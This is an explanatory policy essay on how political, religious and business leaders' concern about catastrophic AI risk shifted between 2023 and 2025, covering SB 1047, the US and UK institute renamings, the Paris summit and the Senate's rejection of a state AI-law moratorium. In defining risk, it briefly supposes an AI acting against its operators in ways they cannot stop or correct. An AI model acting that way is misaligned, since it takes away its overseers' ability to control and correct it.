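# Renewed concern about AI risk among political, religious and business leaders in 2025

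## The turn from safety to competition, and what would count against it

In 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies and the governments of 28 countries warned that advanced artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe. By the summer of 2025 the United States had made global dominance in AI its declared policy, and Britain had removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute. Yet during 2025 senators of both parties, state attorneys general, church leaders and populist conservatives opposed letting AI companies develop the technology as they liked. Some wanted to protect children from chatbots, some feared for jobs, and some feared human extinction. It is unclear whether they shared a single concern, or whether it was the same one raised in 2023.

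These people are an elite in the sense that their office, wealth, expertise or following lets them shape policy directly, as most of the public cannot. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass harm, either because people misuse it (to make a biological weapon, say) or because they lose control of it. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Much of the worry about it concerns superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Present harms, by contrast, are damage that people already attribute to AI products, such as harm to children, fraud, lost jobs and deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, recordings or videos).

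### From Bletchley to the AI Action Plan

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. No leader of Meta signed the statement.

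Governments followed that autumn. President Joe Biden had recently grown more worried after watching a Tom Cruise film about a rogue machine, according to a former aide cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). On 30 October he signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute, to make developers of potentially dangerous systems share their safety test results with the government. Two days later, ministers and officials met at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union, including China and the United States, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through either intentional misuse or "unintended issues of control". Britain also set up what ministers described to the UK Parliament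 as the world's first AI Safety Institute, and appointed Bengio to lead an international report on the science.

Most of the reversal took ten months. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a state bill against catastrophic AI harm. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as Reuters reported in *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). He issued a replacement three days later, which the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made "America's global AI dominance" the aim of policy and directed officials to find and undo agency actions under the old order that stood in the way of that aim.

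In February the AI Action Summit met in Paris. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement. The headline of Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) overstates the episode, because the text, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) also published, set out to advance the public interest and bridge digital divides. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed. It reports that Britain refused partly because the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance, which is hardly a complaint about too much safety.

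Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In July the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for cutting "red tape" and limiting some federal funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective, while leaving "prudent" state laws alone.

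The change appears to have been partial. Vance closed in Paris by granting that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". The Action Plan emphasises dominance, but it also includes a research programme on interpreting and controlling AI systems, government tests of whether frontier models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In London the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the AI Security Institute's work "won't change", though it would leave bias and free speech to others. Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told a parliamentary committee chair that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, a fairly plain reference to loss of control.

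Observers disagreed about the American renaming. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a real pivot, away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's reading is more accurate on testing, since the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) assigns CAISI to evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Carvao's is more accurate on obligation, since Biden's order compelled developers to hand over test results, whereas CAISI works through voluntary agreements. In the same release, the department also tells CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", a phrase that is hard to apply to loss of control, which people mostly fear in systems that do not exist yet.

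### SB 1047

The California bill was the most serious attempt of the period to turn the language of 2023 into law, and later state bills borrowed from it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill.

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and laws identify them by training compute, revenue or both. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and cost more than $100 million, along with expensive adaptations of such models. The California State Assembly's analysis of a later bill, SB 53, describes a compute threshold and, for "large" frontier developers, a revenue threshold that legislators had raised from $100 million to $500 million.

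The bill's target was "critical harm", which it defined in some detail:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on that same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a human did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

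The clause about limited oversight comes close to describing loss of control, but it is broader, because a model can act with little oversight and still do what its operator wants.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down fully, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the bill would have required testing for critical harm, and it would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and the bill would have protected employees who reported dangers from retaliation. The attorney general could have sued over violations, with penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training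 compute, and 30 percent for a repeat, where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model right at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

An analysis for the California State Assembly called these requirements "not onerous" and said the risk assessments largely matched what developers already claimed to do. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. OpenAI's chief executive and the head of Google DeepMind had both signed the extinction statement, yet their companies fought the first American bill that would have backed it with legal requirements. This does not prove the signatures insincere, since a person can believe that AI might end humanity and also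 believe that a particular bill is a bad remedy. But a signature in May 2023 did little to predict how a company would lobby in 2024.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, and a law aimed only at the large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill also took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But Newsom accepted that there was a problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. He also listed the dangers, most of them present harms, that the legislature's other proposals addressed: misinformation and deepfakes, online privacy,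 disruption of work, and threats to democracy and critical infrastructure.

In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the veto left the companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses but did not. Such overrides are rare, according to KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills*.

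### Who can make AI law in the United States

A federal bill becomes law when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it. If the president vetoes it, Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, but certain budget bills can pass with a bare majority, which gives party leaders a reason to attach other business to them. Most bills never get out of committee, so a senator who introduces one takes a public position and uses some staff time, but the bill usually has no other effect.

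An executive order is quicker to issue than a law, but weaker. It directs federal agencies under powers the president already has, and the next president can cancel it with a signature, as Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI.

States can regulate business within their borders without waiting for Congress, subject to the Constitution, and one large state can affect a whole industry. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can use existing consumer-protection laws to demand documents, investigate and sue. They can also negotiate settlements that change how a product works. Most are directly elected, so they have a reason to look for cases that voters care about.

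Congress can override state AI laws with federal law, which is called preemption, and it need not replace them with federal rules. The ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99–1 in July 2025, would have blocked them without a replacement. Wiener's bill included a clause under which it would give way to any federal law that preempted it. A president cannot preempt a state statute merely by ordering it, but an administration can pressure states through federal funding, as the Action Plan proposed.

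### Four tests of evidence

All of this makes 2025 hard to interpret. A bishop's warning, an attorney general's lawsuit and a senator's bill can all pass for "concern about AI", but adding them up would produce a large total that means very little. It is more useful to sort them by what the person was worried about, whether they risked or gave up anything by acting, whether the act bound anyone, and whether it lasted.

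We need to identify what a leader is worried about first, because that determines what the leader's actions can be evidence for. An official who sues a chatbot company over harm to a teenager has shown concern about harm to teenagers. The official may also worry about superintelligence, but the lawsuit is no evidence of that. Still, a law on present harms can create a reporting duty, a regulator or a coalition that later helps address catastrophic risk too, so its effects may extend well beyond the concerns that led legislators to pass it. That claim is about the law's consequences and needs separate evidence.

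A costly signal is a statement or act that loses its author money, votes, allies or freedom of action, which makes it better evidence of belief. Signing the extinction statement took little more than confirming the signature with the organisers by email or personal contact. Some statements may even benefit their authors. Vance argued in Paris that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent, since established firms can bear compliance costs that would put a smaller rival out of business. This suspicion is reasonable, but it cannot settle a case alone. Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047 fits self-interest and sincere worry equally well, while Google, Meta and OpenAI were clearly incumbents and opposed the bill.

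A senator who signs an open letter calling for a halt to superintelligence takes a clear position at little political risk. Voting against a bill that party leaders want, in order to protect the home state's AI laws, is much stronger evidence of conviction, because it can lose the senator a committee post, a president's endorsement or a primary election. But the motive for the vote is less clear. It may be fear of losing control of AI, concern for songwriters' royalties, or a dislike of Washington overruling the states. In a good deal of the evidence from 2025, the acts that carry more risk are likewise harder to interpret. The risk of a vote also varies, since breaking with the party is dangerous for a senator acting alone but nearly safe when almost every colleague does the same.

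Few measures on AI risk before 2025 were binding. At Bletchley, governments "resolved" to cooperate but took on no duties that other governments could enforce. The companies' safety commitments were voluntary. Biden's order did bind developers, within limits, and SB 1047 would have bound them more tightly. The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence did not bind anyone, even its signatories. Binding rules also vary in strictness. For example, a duty to publish a safety plan leaves a company much freer than a ban on releasing a dangerous model.

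The slowest test is whether a position lasts. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. The United States joined the Bletchley declaration in November 2023, and by February 2025 its vice president was making light of AI safety in Paris. The same test applies to the turn toward competition, since renaming an institute or giving a speech at one summit is no better proof of settled conviction than signing a letter.

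## Three readings of the 2025 evidence

People who followed AI politics in 2025 drew three conclusions from the same events. Some thought that worry about catastrophe survived only among people with little power over policy. Others saw the start of a political turn against the AI companies that would eventually bring binding rules. Still others thought the opposition was real but came from worries about children, jobs, the authority of the states and the power of Big Tech, and should not be counted as concern about catastrophe.

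A person can hold "a different worry" together with either "marginal persistence" or "early reversal", because it is about the content of the concern and the other two are about its strength. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy cited below under more than one reading, thought both that safety advocates were losing and that most opponents of the AI companies did not share the advocates' reasons.

### Marginal persistence

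The gloomiest accounts came from people who wanted safety policy to succeed. In December 2024, before Trump returned to office, Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, looked back on the two years since ChatGPT's release and judged the political opening "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". He explained why in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, after the Paris summit in February 2025. A cause can move politicians because voters rank it highly, because a party has adopted it, or because its drawbacks are small enough for both parties to pass it quietly. Leicht argued that AI safety had none of these advantages. People told pollsters they favoured safety rules but left the subject out when asked what mattered most, so it was "no vote winner yet". Republicans associated it with Biden, yet Democrats barely protested when Vance disowned it. Its demands also had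 serious drawbacks, since they could reduce growth and make the US appear to be losing a race to China.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, was angrier. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, he summed up Vance's stance on ensuring human survival as "He is against it." That is unfair, since Vance's speech conceded that some safety concerns remained, but it conveys the mood among safety advocates. Diplomatic language had begun shifting away from risk before the speech. According to Lawfare, the G7, the group of large rich democracies, went from a code of conduct focused on risks, including models that might replicate themselves, to texts in 2024 that paired the risks with benefits.

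The White House thought events had refuted the worriers. On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, declared on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) covered the post the next day, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the full text with approval. The post disputes the forecast of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. Sacks reasoned that if this were under way, one company should be pulling ahead. Instead, he saw five American companies with models of similar ability, which kept overtaking one another and were developing different specialities. He also thought predictions of mass job loss were overblown, because the models could not set their own goals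 and needed people to prompt them and check their work. He allowed that "this could change".

The argument has some force against the fear of a single runaway leader. It does not address misuse, since someone could still use a model from one of the five competing companies to build a weapon. It also does not rule out loss of control, which could happen slowly. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has written a book on the control problem, told the journalist Garrison Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". But Sacks's role as an adviser to the president mattered more to the politics of 2025 than whether he was right.

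The same side was also well funded. In August the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates). It had more than $100 million, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said it would support "leaders who understand the promise of AI", in a post quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025). Meanwhile, companies kept building data centres on an enormous scale without knowing whether demand would fill them.

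By December the advocates themselves sounded beleaguered. Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or promote AI safety for Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, whose introduction describes them as "on the back foot" after talk of an investment bubble and a disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, had called the idea of imminent human-level AI "effectively proven wrong". Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the cautionary forecast *AI 2027*, said that "AI policy seems to be getting worse". Advocates could still point to the European Union's AI Act, a new California law and some interest in Congress, which had passed no law on catastrophic risk, but they feared for all three.

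Holders of this view can treat the Senate's rejection of the moratorium as a minor setback. In July 2025 the R Street Institute published *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, and in December Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) said the order delivered a key priority of the industry against the wishes of voters and of his own party's elected leaders. According to Briefly's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says*, one House lawmaker who had backed the moratorium said in 2026 that its sponsors had never expected it to get out of committee, and that people "took the wrong message" from its defeat. This is a convenient claim for someone on the losing side, but it is a fair warning against treating one vote as a verdict on AI policy.

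Opponents of the concern about AI risk did not behave as if it were marginal, which is the main problem for the marginal persistence reading. The leaders of Leading the Future justified their spending by pointing to "a vast force out there that’s looking to slow down AI deployment", as Fortune (2025) reported. Fundraisers have good reason to exaggerate an enemy. Still, by January 2026 Sacks was warning that pessimism could lose America the AI race, according to Fortune (2026). That warning is hard to reconcile with his announcement five months earlier that the pessimists had been wrong and the outlook was good.

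### Early reversal

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), a commentary published on 27 May, five weeks before the Senate voted, acknowledged that the industry seemed to be winning. Technology executives had travelled with the president and signed large contracts, Biden's order was gone, and Congress was considering the moratorium. But the commentary predicted that as people documented and publicised abuses, "the political tides will turn and people will demand action". It based this prediction on the history of cars, television and the internet, whose promoters had advertised the benefits before problems accumulated, the public called for intervention, and governments responded with rules. In a survey it cited, 72 percent of American adults had concerns about AI, and doubts about new technology crossed party lines more than most political opinions do.

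Some people thought the turn had come early, when the Senate rejected a 10-year ban on state-level AI regulation. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, who saw "massive bipartisan opposition to letting AI companies run amok". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that he could not recall the technology industry suffering such a defeat (*How MAGA learned to love AI safety*).

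The most telling comments came from supporters of the failed moratorium on state AI regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, first suggested the moratorium in 2024. In July 2025 he complained that "a populist movement that is hell-bent on destroying a digital technology sector" threatened the administration's priorities, as quoted in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. Lovely, who opposed Thierer on most of this, agreed with one of the idea's originators that the defeat was "a major turning point in U.S. technology policy" in Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Turner Loesel, an analyst at another free-market institute, was calmer. In *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI* (2025), he urged states not to mistake the vote for permission to regulate, but even he expected a separate moratorium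 bill to be "dead on arrival".

More forecasts followed at the end of the year from the Odd Lots podcast episode *The Politics of AI Are About to Explode* (2025), the Fortune newsletter writer Goldman (2025) and the Institute for Family Studies' *The Coming War Over AI Will Define The 2026 Midterms* (2025). McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* (2026) extended the argument to the next presidential race. The worries each forecaster expected to drive the backlash are as informative as the predictions.

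| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | Worries named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2025 | Brookings | Political tides will turn as abuses come to light | Privacy, bias, cyberattacks, lack of transparency |
| 19 November 2025 | Odd Lots | AI will "almost certainly" be big in the 2028 election and probably in the 2026 midterms | Bailouts, electricity prices, jobs, unreliable outputs |
| 23 December 2025 | Goldman | Growing social and political backlash in 2026 | Jobs, data centres, unequal gains |
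| 31 December 2025 | Institute for Family Studies | AI will become a central midterm issue | Jobs, energy prices, privacy, children's safety |
| 2026 | McGuire | AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 election | Jobs, hacking, engineered viruses, surveillance, military rivalry |

None of the four forecasts from 2025 lists loss of control or mass casualties. McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, does include catastrophic misuse, and wrote that leading American developers were by then withholding their most advanced models because they feared it. So the people who most confidently expected a reversal in 2025 mostly expected present harms to cause it. The backlash they predicted could happen and still do nothing about catastrophic risk.

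The forecasts are also weak because "backlash" is so vague that almost any bad news for the industry would confirm it. The reform cycle may not work for this industry either. Critics of the moratorium pointed out that Congress had passed no significant new technology rules in decades, despite plenty of complaints about the internet. The Take It Down Act of 2025, against non-consensual deepfakes, is a counterexample, but it was an easy cause and had the first lady's endorsement. McGuire also conceded that AI did not appear on Gallup's latest list of the issues Americans consider most important.

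### A different worry

Senators who opposed the moratorium seldom cited catastrophe as their reason. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the amendment, feared that the moratorium would let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, spoke of children, local communities and billionaires. Thierer told reporters that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" was "the differentiating factor" in the Republican split, according to the R Street Institute's *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*. Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025) similarly reported that people on the right feared for states' power to protect children on social media and believed technology companies had silenced conservatives.

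Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that does care about advanced AI, helped to organise the opposition to the moratorium on AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, said in MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that the proposal failed partly because it threatened laws voters valued on children's safety, artists' rights and consumer protection. Leicht made a more general claim in September, writing in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that support for regulating AI was "not primarily motivated by the safety canon", meaning the standard arguments about misuse and loss of control. Some opponents of the AI companies rejected those arguments outright. The investor Roger McNamee, a fierce critic of Silicon Valley, told Woolf that companies had started talking about the probability of doom to make their products look revolutionary.

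The best measurement comes from *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages, which forces trade-offs that a rating scale does not. Jobs ranked first, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so messages about catastrophe were not uniformly unpopular.

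The survey is limited evidence here because it shows which messages move people to sign a petition or contact a representative, not what they believe, and because it sampled the public rather than the elite. People can think extinction is possible and still find a message about their job more compelling. Accounts of what people believe also conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about loss of control held steady at around 60 percent in various polls, while *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that it fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Both cite research by the Seismic Foundation. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that the public ranked AI low among important problems, which fits Leicht's complaint that safety won approval but few votes.

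These findings also bear on a theory Sacks proposed in November 2025. He blamed American distrust of AI on "propaganda money", more than $1 billion from a few donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks contrasted the 83 percent of Chinese respondents who thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms with 39 percent of Americans. If he were right, the concern would be shallow and might disappear with the funding. But the two countries differ in far more than the spending of a few philanthropists. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also told Roytburg that most people's fears are "not the ones the billionaires talk about". If the donors' money had shaped public opinion, it would presumably have made people fear extinction,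 but that was the theme that moved them least.

Some critics go further and say that accountability for existing systems deserves the attention anyway. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argued this in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They said they took long-term risks seriously but thought extreme positions about superintelligence led to bad governance.

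### Whether a coalition needs a shared motive

One reply is that a law binds companies regardless of why people supported it. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute made this case in April 2026, when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". All four had endorsed a declaration whose aims included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable.

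Some versions of this reading are more careful. In 2025 Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, advised safety advocates to take governments' lack of interest as given and look for measures that also serve other goals. Her examples in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* were using AI to develop vaccines, improving governments' ability to track what models can do, and preparing for AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure. She insisted that the other goal be genuine. Trippenbach and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their survey, which was that worry about jobs and children could make AI a more prominent issue and so create demand for structural rules that reduce the larger risks. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the subjects connect anyway, since fears of job loss, cyberattack and mass surveillance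 lead naturally to the question of whether people will keep control.

This is plausible for some measures and much less so for others. A duty to report incidents or protect whistleblowers could serve nearly everyone in such a coalition. An age check on a chatbot would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and a limit on how capable models may become would divide people who want safer products from people who want no superintelligence at all. Leicht thought this mismatch was dangerous because many policies would satisfy voters who want AI regulated without making advanced AI safer, and politicians would choose the easier ones. He also feared that a popular movement would come to focus on whichever grievance was strongest. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a study of protest for the research group Social Change Lab, told Transformer that climate campaigners had managed a similar range of concerns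 because they agreed on one goal, slowing and reversing warming. She was unsure whether the groups worried about AI could agree on one.

Leicht also raised the problem of authenticity. He credited the moratorium's defeat to popular opposition that senators believed was genuine, and warned that if safety donors built a movement, officials would dismiss all public concern as manufactured. Two months later, before donors had built such a movement, Sacks made much the same accusation. By 2026 Shakeel Hashim of Transformer thought that populism might be the only way to get catastrophic risk a hearing. But in *AI populism's safety problem* he judged that "the foundations look shaky", because in some primaries safety advocates were already opposing progressives who gave existential risk little weight. In *A deal not worth making*, he described a possible compromise. Congress would legislate on transparency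 for frontier developers and give CAISI formal authority, and would preempt state laws only on those subjects. He argued that such a law could pass without alienating coalition partners, who would presumably keep their state laws on everything else.

### Four questions that separate the readings

What people feared is the easiest question to investigate, because politicians constantly explain their positions. If they mostly talked about children, songwriters and states' rights, that would support the different-worry reading. References to mass harm or loss of control, especially in the operative clauses of bills, would support early reversal. Marginal persistence would be supported if everyone who mentioned catastrophe in 2025 had already been doing so in 2023, so the most informative evidence is whether anyone had newly become concerned about it. Geoffrey Hinton thought some people had,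 and told Lovely that the biggest recent change was that people who are "hard to dismiss", such as Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, now called the technology dangerous.

It is harder to establish whether the concern led to binding rules or whether the people who voiced it gave anything up for it. A law that imposed duties concerning catastrophic harm over the industry's objections would be strong evidence of reversal, as would politicians accepting the loss of donors or allies over the issue. Letters and stalled bills would be consistent with marginal persistence. If the only binding rules were for chatbots, that would suggest a different worry. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, predicted in December 2025 that Congress would regulate how chatbots deal with children and teenagers during 2026.

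Concern among American legislators alone would also leave a large gap, because executives decide what to build and other countries have their own companies. The precedents were poor. According to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025), Silicon Valley ignored the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month halt in training. Sam Altman asked Congress for regulation in 2023 but told it in May 2025 that none was needed, according to Brookings. In March 2025 Leicht published a post in *Threading the Needle* entitled "The Early Death of International AI Governance". But the campaign group ControlAI had persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians to back safety measures, and Hinton reported that he and Schmidt had met and warned Shanghai's party secretary, a member of China's Politburo. The early-reversal reading would gain support if executives accepted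 costly limits on frontier models or governments resumed the Bletchley commitments. If companies changed only their products for minors, that would favour the reading that this is a different worry, and if neither companies nor governments moved, marginal persistence would look right.

The last question is whether concern could grow without a shock. Waging Nonviolence (2025) observed in June that movements often gather around a disaster, as opposition to nuclear power did after Chernobyl, and that AI had not yet had one. A year later Matt Gertken, a strategist at BCA Research, described two routes in the Financial Times' *The coming rise of anti-AI populism*: a galvanising event, such as a major cyberattack or sudden economic disruption, or gradual pressure from job losses, inflation and inequality. Smaller shocks may also have an effect. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Americans hardly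 searched for "AI regulation" until news of suicides linked to chatbots spread in late August 2025.

Leicht distrusted any strategy that depended on a wake-up call, since AI "could go well up until it goes really badly" and the first serious accident might itself be the catastrophe. A disaster would also be almost useless for judging the 2025 evidence, because it would raise concern whichever account was true. If support for rules on catastrophic risk grew steadily without a disaster, that would favour early reversal, whereas a decline once the headlines passed would favour marginal persistence. Growth that followed layoffs, electricity bills and harm to children would suggest that people were worried about something other than catastrophic risk.

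## What the Senate rejected in its 99–1 vote

The moratorium on state AI laws reached the Senate as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. In the text the law firm DLA Piper analysed, one section would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Shortly before the vote, the drafters exempted laws that impose criminal penalties. The moratorium would have made nearly every other state AI law unenforceable, including those already in force.

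### From a ban to a grant condition

The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions that mainly concern policy rather than money out of budget bills that can pass by a simple majority. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, judges whether each provision complies. A ban on enforcing state laws involves no spending or revenue, and on 3 June a Democratic senator promised to object formally on that ground, in a speech published in the Congressional Record's *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025).

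Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, avoided the problem by making the ban a condition of federal spending. The government already had a $42.45 billion programme, BEAD, to help states extend broadband. According to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025), the Senate text added $500 million to the programme and required states that wanted funding to stop enforcing their AI laws. Cruz's side now called the moratorium a "temporary pause", though it would still last ten years. The text also set aside $25 million for bulk-purchasing agreements for AI infrastructure, which people who spoke to Axios (2025) said helped the text get past the parliamentarian.

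Under the Byrd rule, the pause had to be a "necessary term or condition" of the spending. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) accepted that a promise not to enforce AI laws could be a term of a grant, but they found two faults in the drafting. First, the plain text put the whole $42.45 billion at risk, not only the new $500 million. Second, it probably let private companies enforce the pause. An AI company sued by a state under that state's AI law could have cited the moratorium as a defence, which has nothing to do with the terms on which the state receives broadband money.

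The first fault had large political consequences because a state that cared about its AI laws could have turned down its share of the new $500 million, an average of $10 million per state, but the full programme was about 85 times as large. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that Senate Democrats had announced on 27 June that the parliamentarian would allow the pause only if it applied to the new money. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, Cruz's office described the result as a "new, optional" programme. Arnold and Bullock thought the text still had both faults on the afternoon of 30 June, hours before the vote.

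The Senate voted on a grant condition and never voted on the House's outright ban. States could in theory refuse the condition, and lawyers disputed how broadly it applied.

### The states and the business groups

State officials began to object while the bill was still in the House. In May, 40 state attorneys general asked congressional leaders to reject the moratorium. On 3 June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states, half of them Republicans, sent their own letter. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary in his first term, then wrote to the party's leaders in Congress. Opposition from outside government ranged from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce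 Committee release by the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington.

The moratorium had support from the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Retail Federation and the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and Club for Growth. Their main argument was that 50 sets of rules would be hardest on start-ups and small firms, which cannot afford the lawyers. This is a serious objection to state regulation, and people who worry about AI can share it. The Consumer Technology Association, for instance, wanted the moratorium to give Congress time to write a national framework, but the bill set no deadline for one.

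### The five-year deal

Blackburn of Tennessee, who eventually brought down the moratorium, did not object to federal preemption itself, but she wanted federal laws on children's online safety, privacy and performers' rights first. At a May hearing on AI imitations of performers, she said that Congress could not call for a moratorium "until we pass something that is federally preemptive", according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Holds Hearing on AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act*. Until then, she meant to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bars people from using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent.

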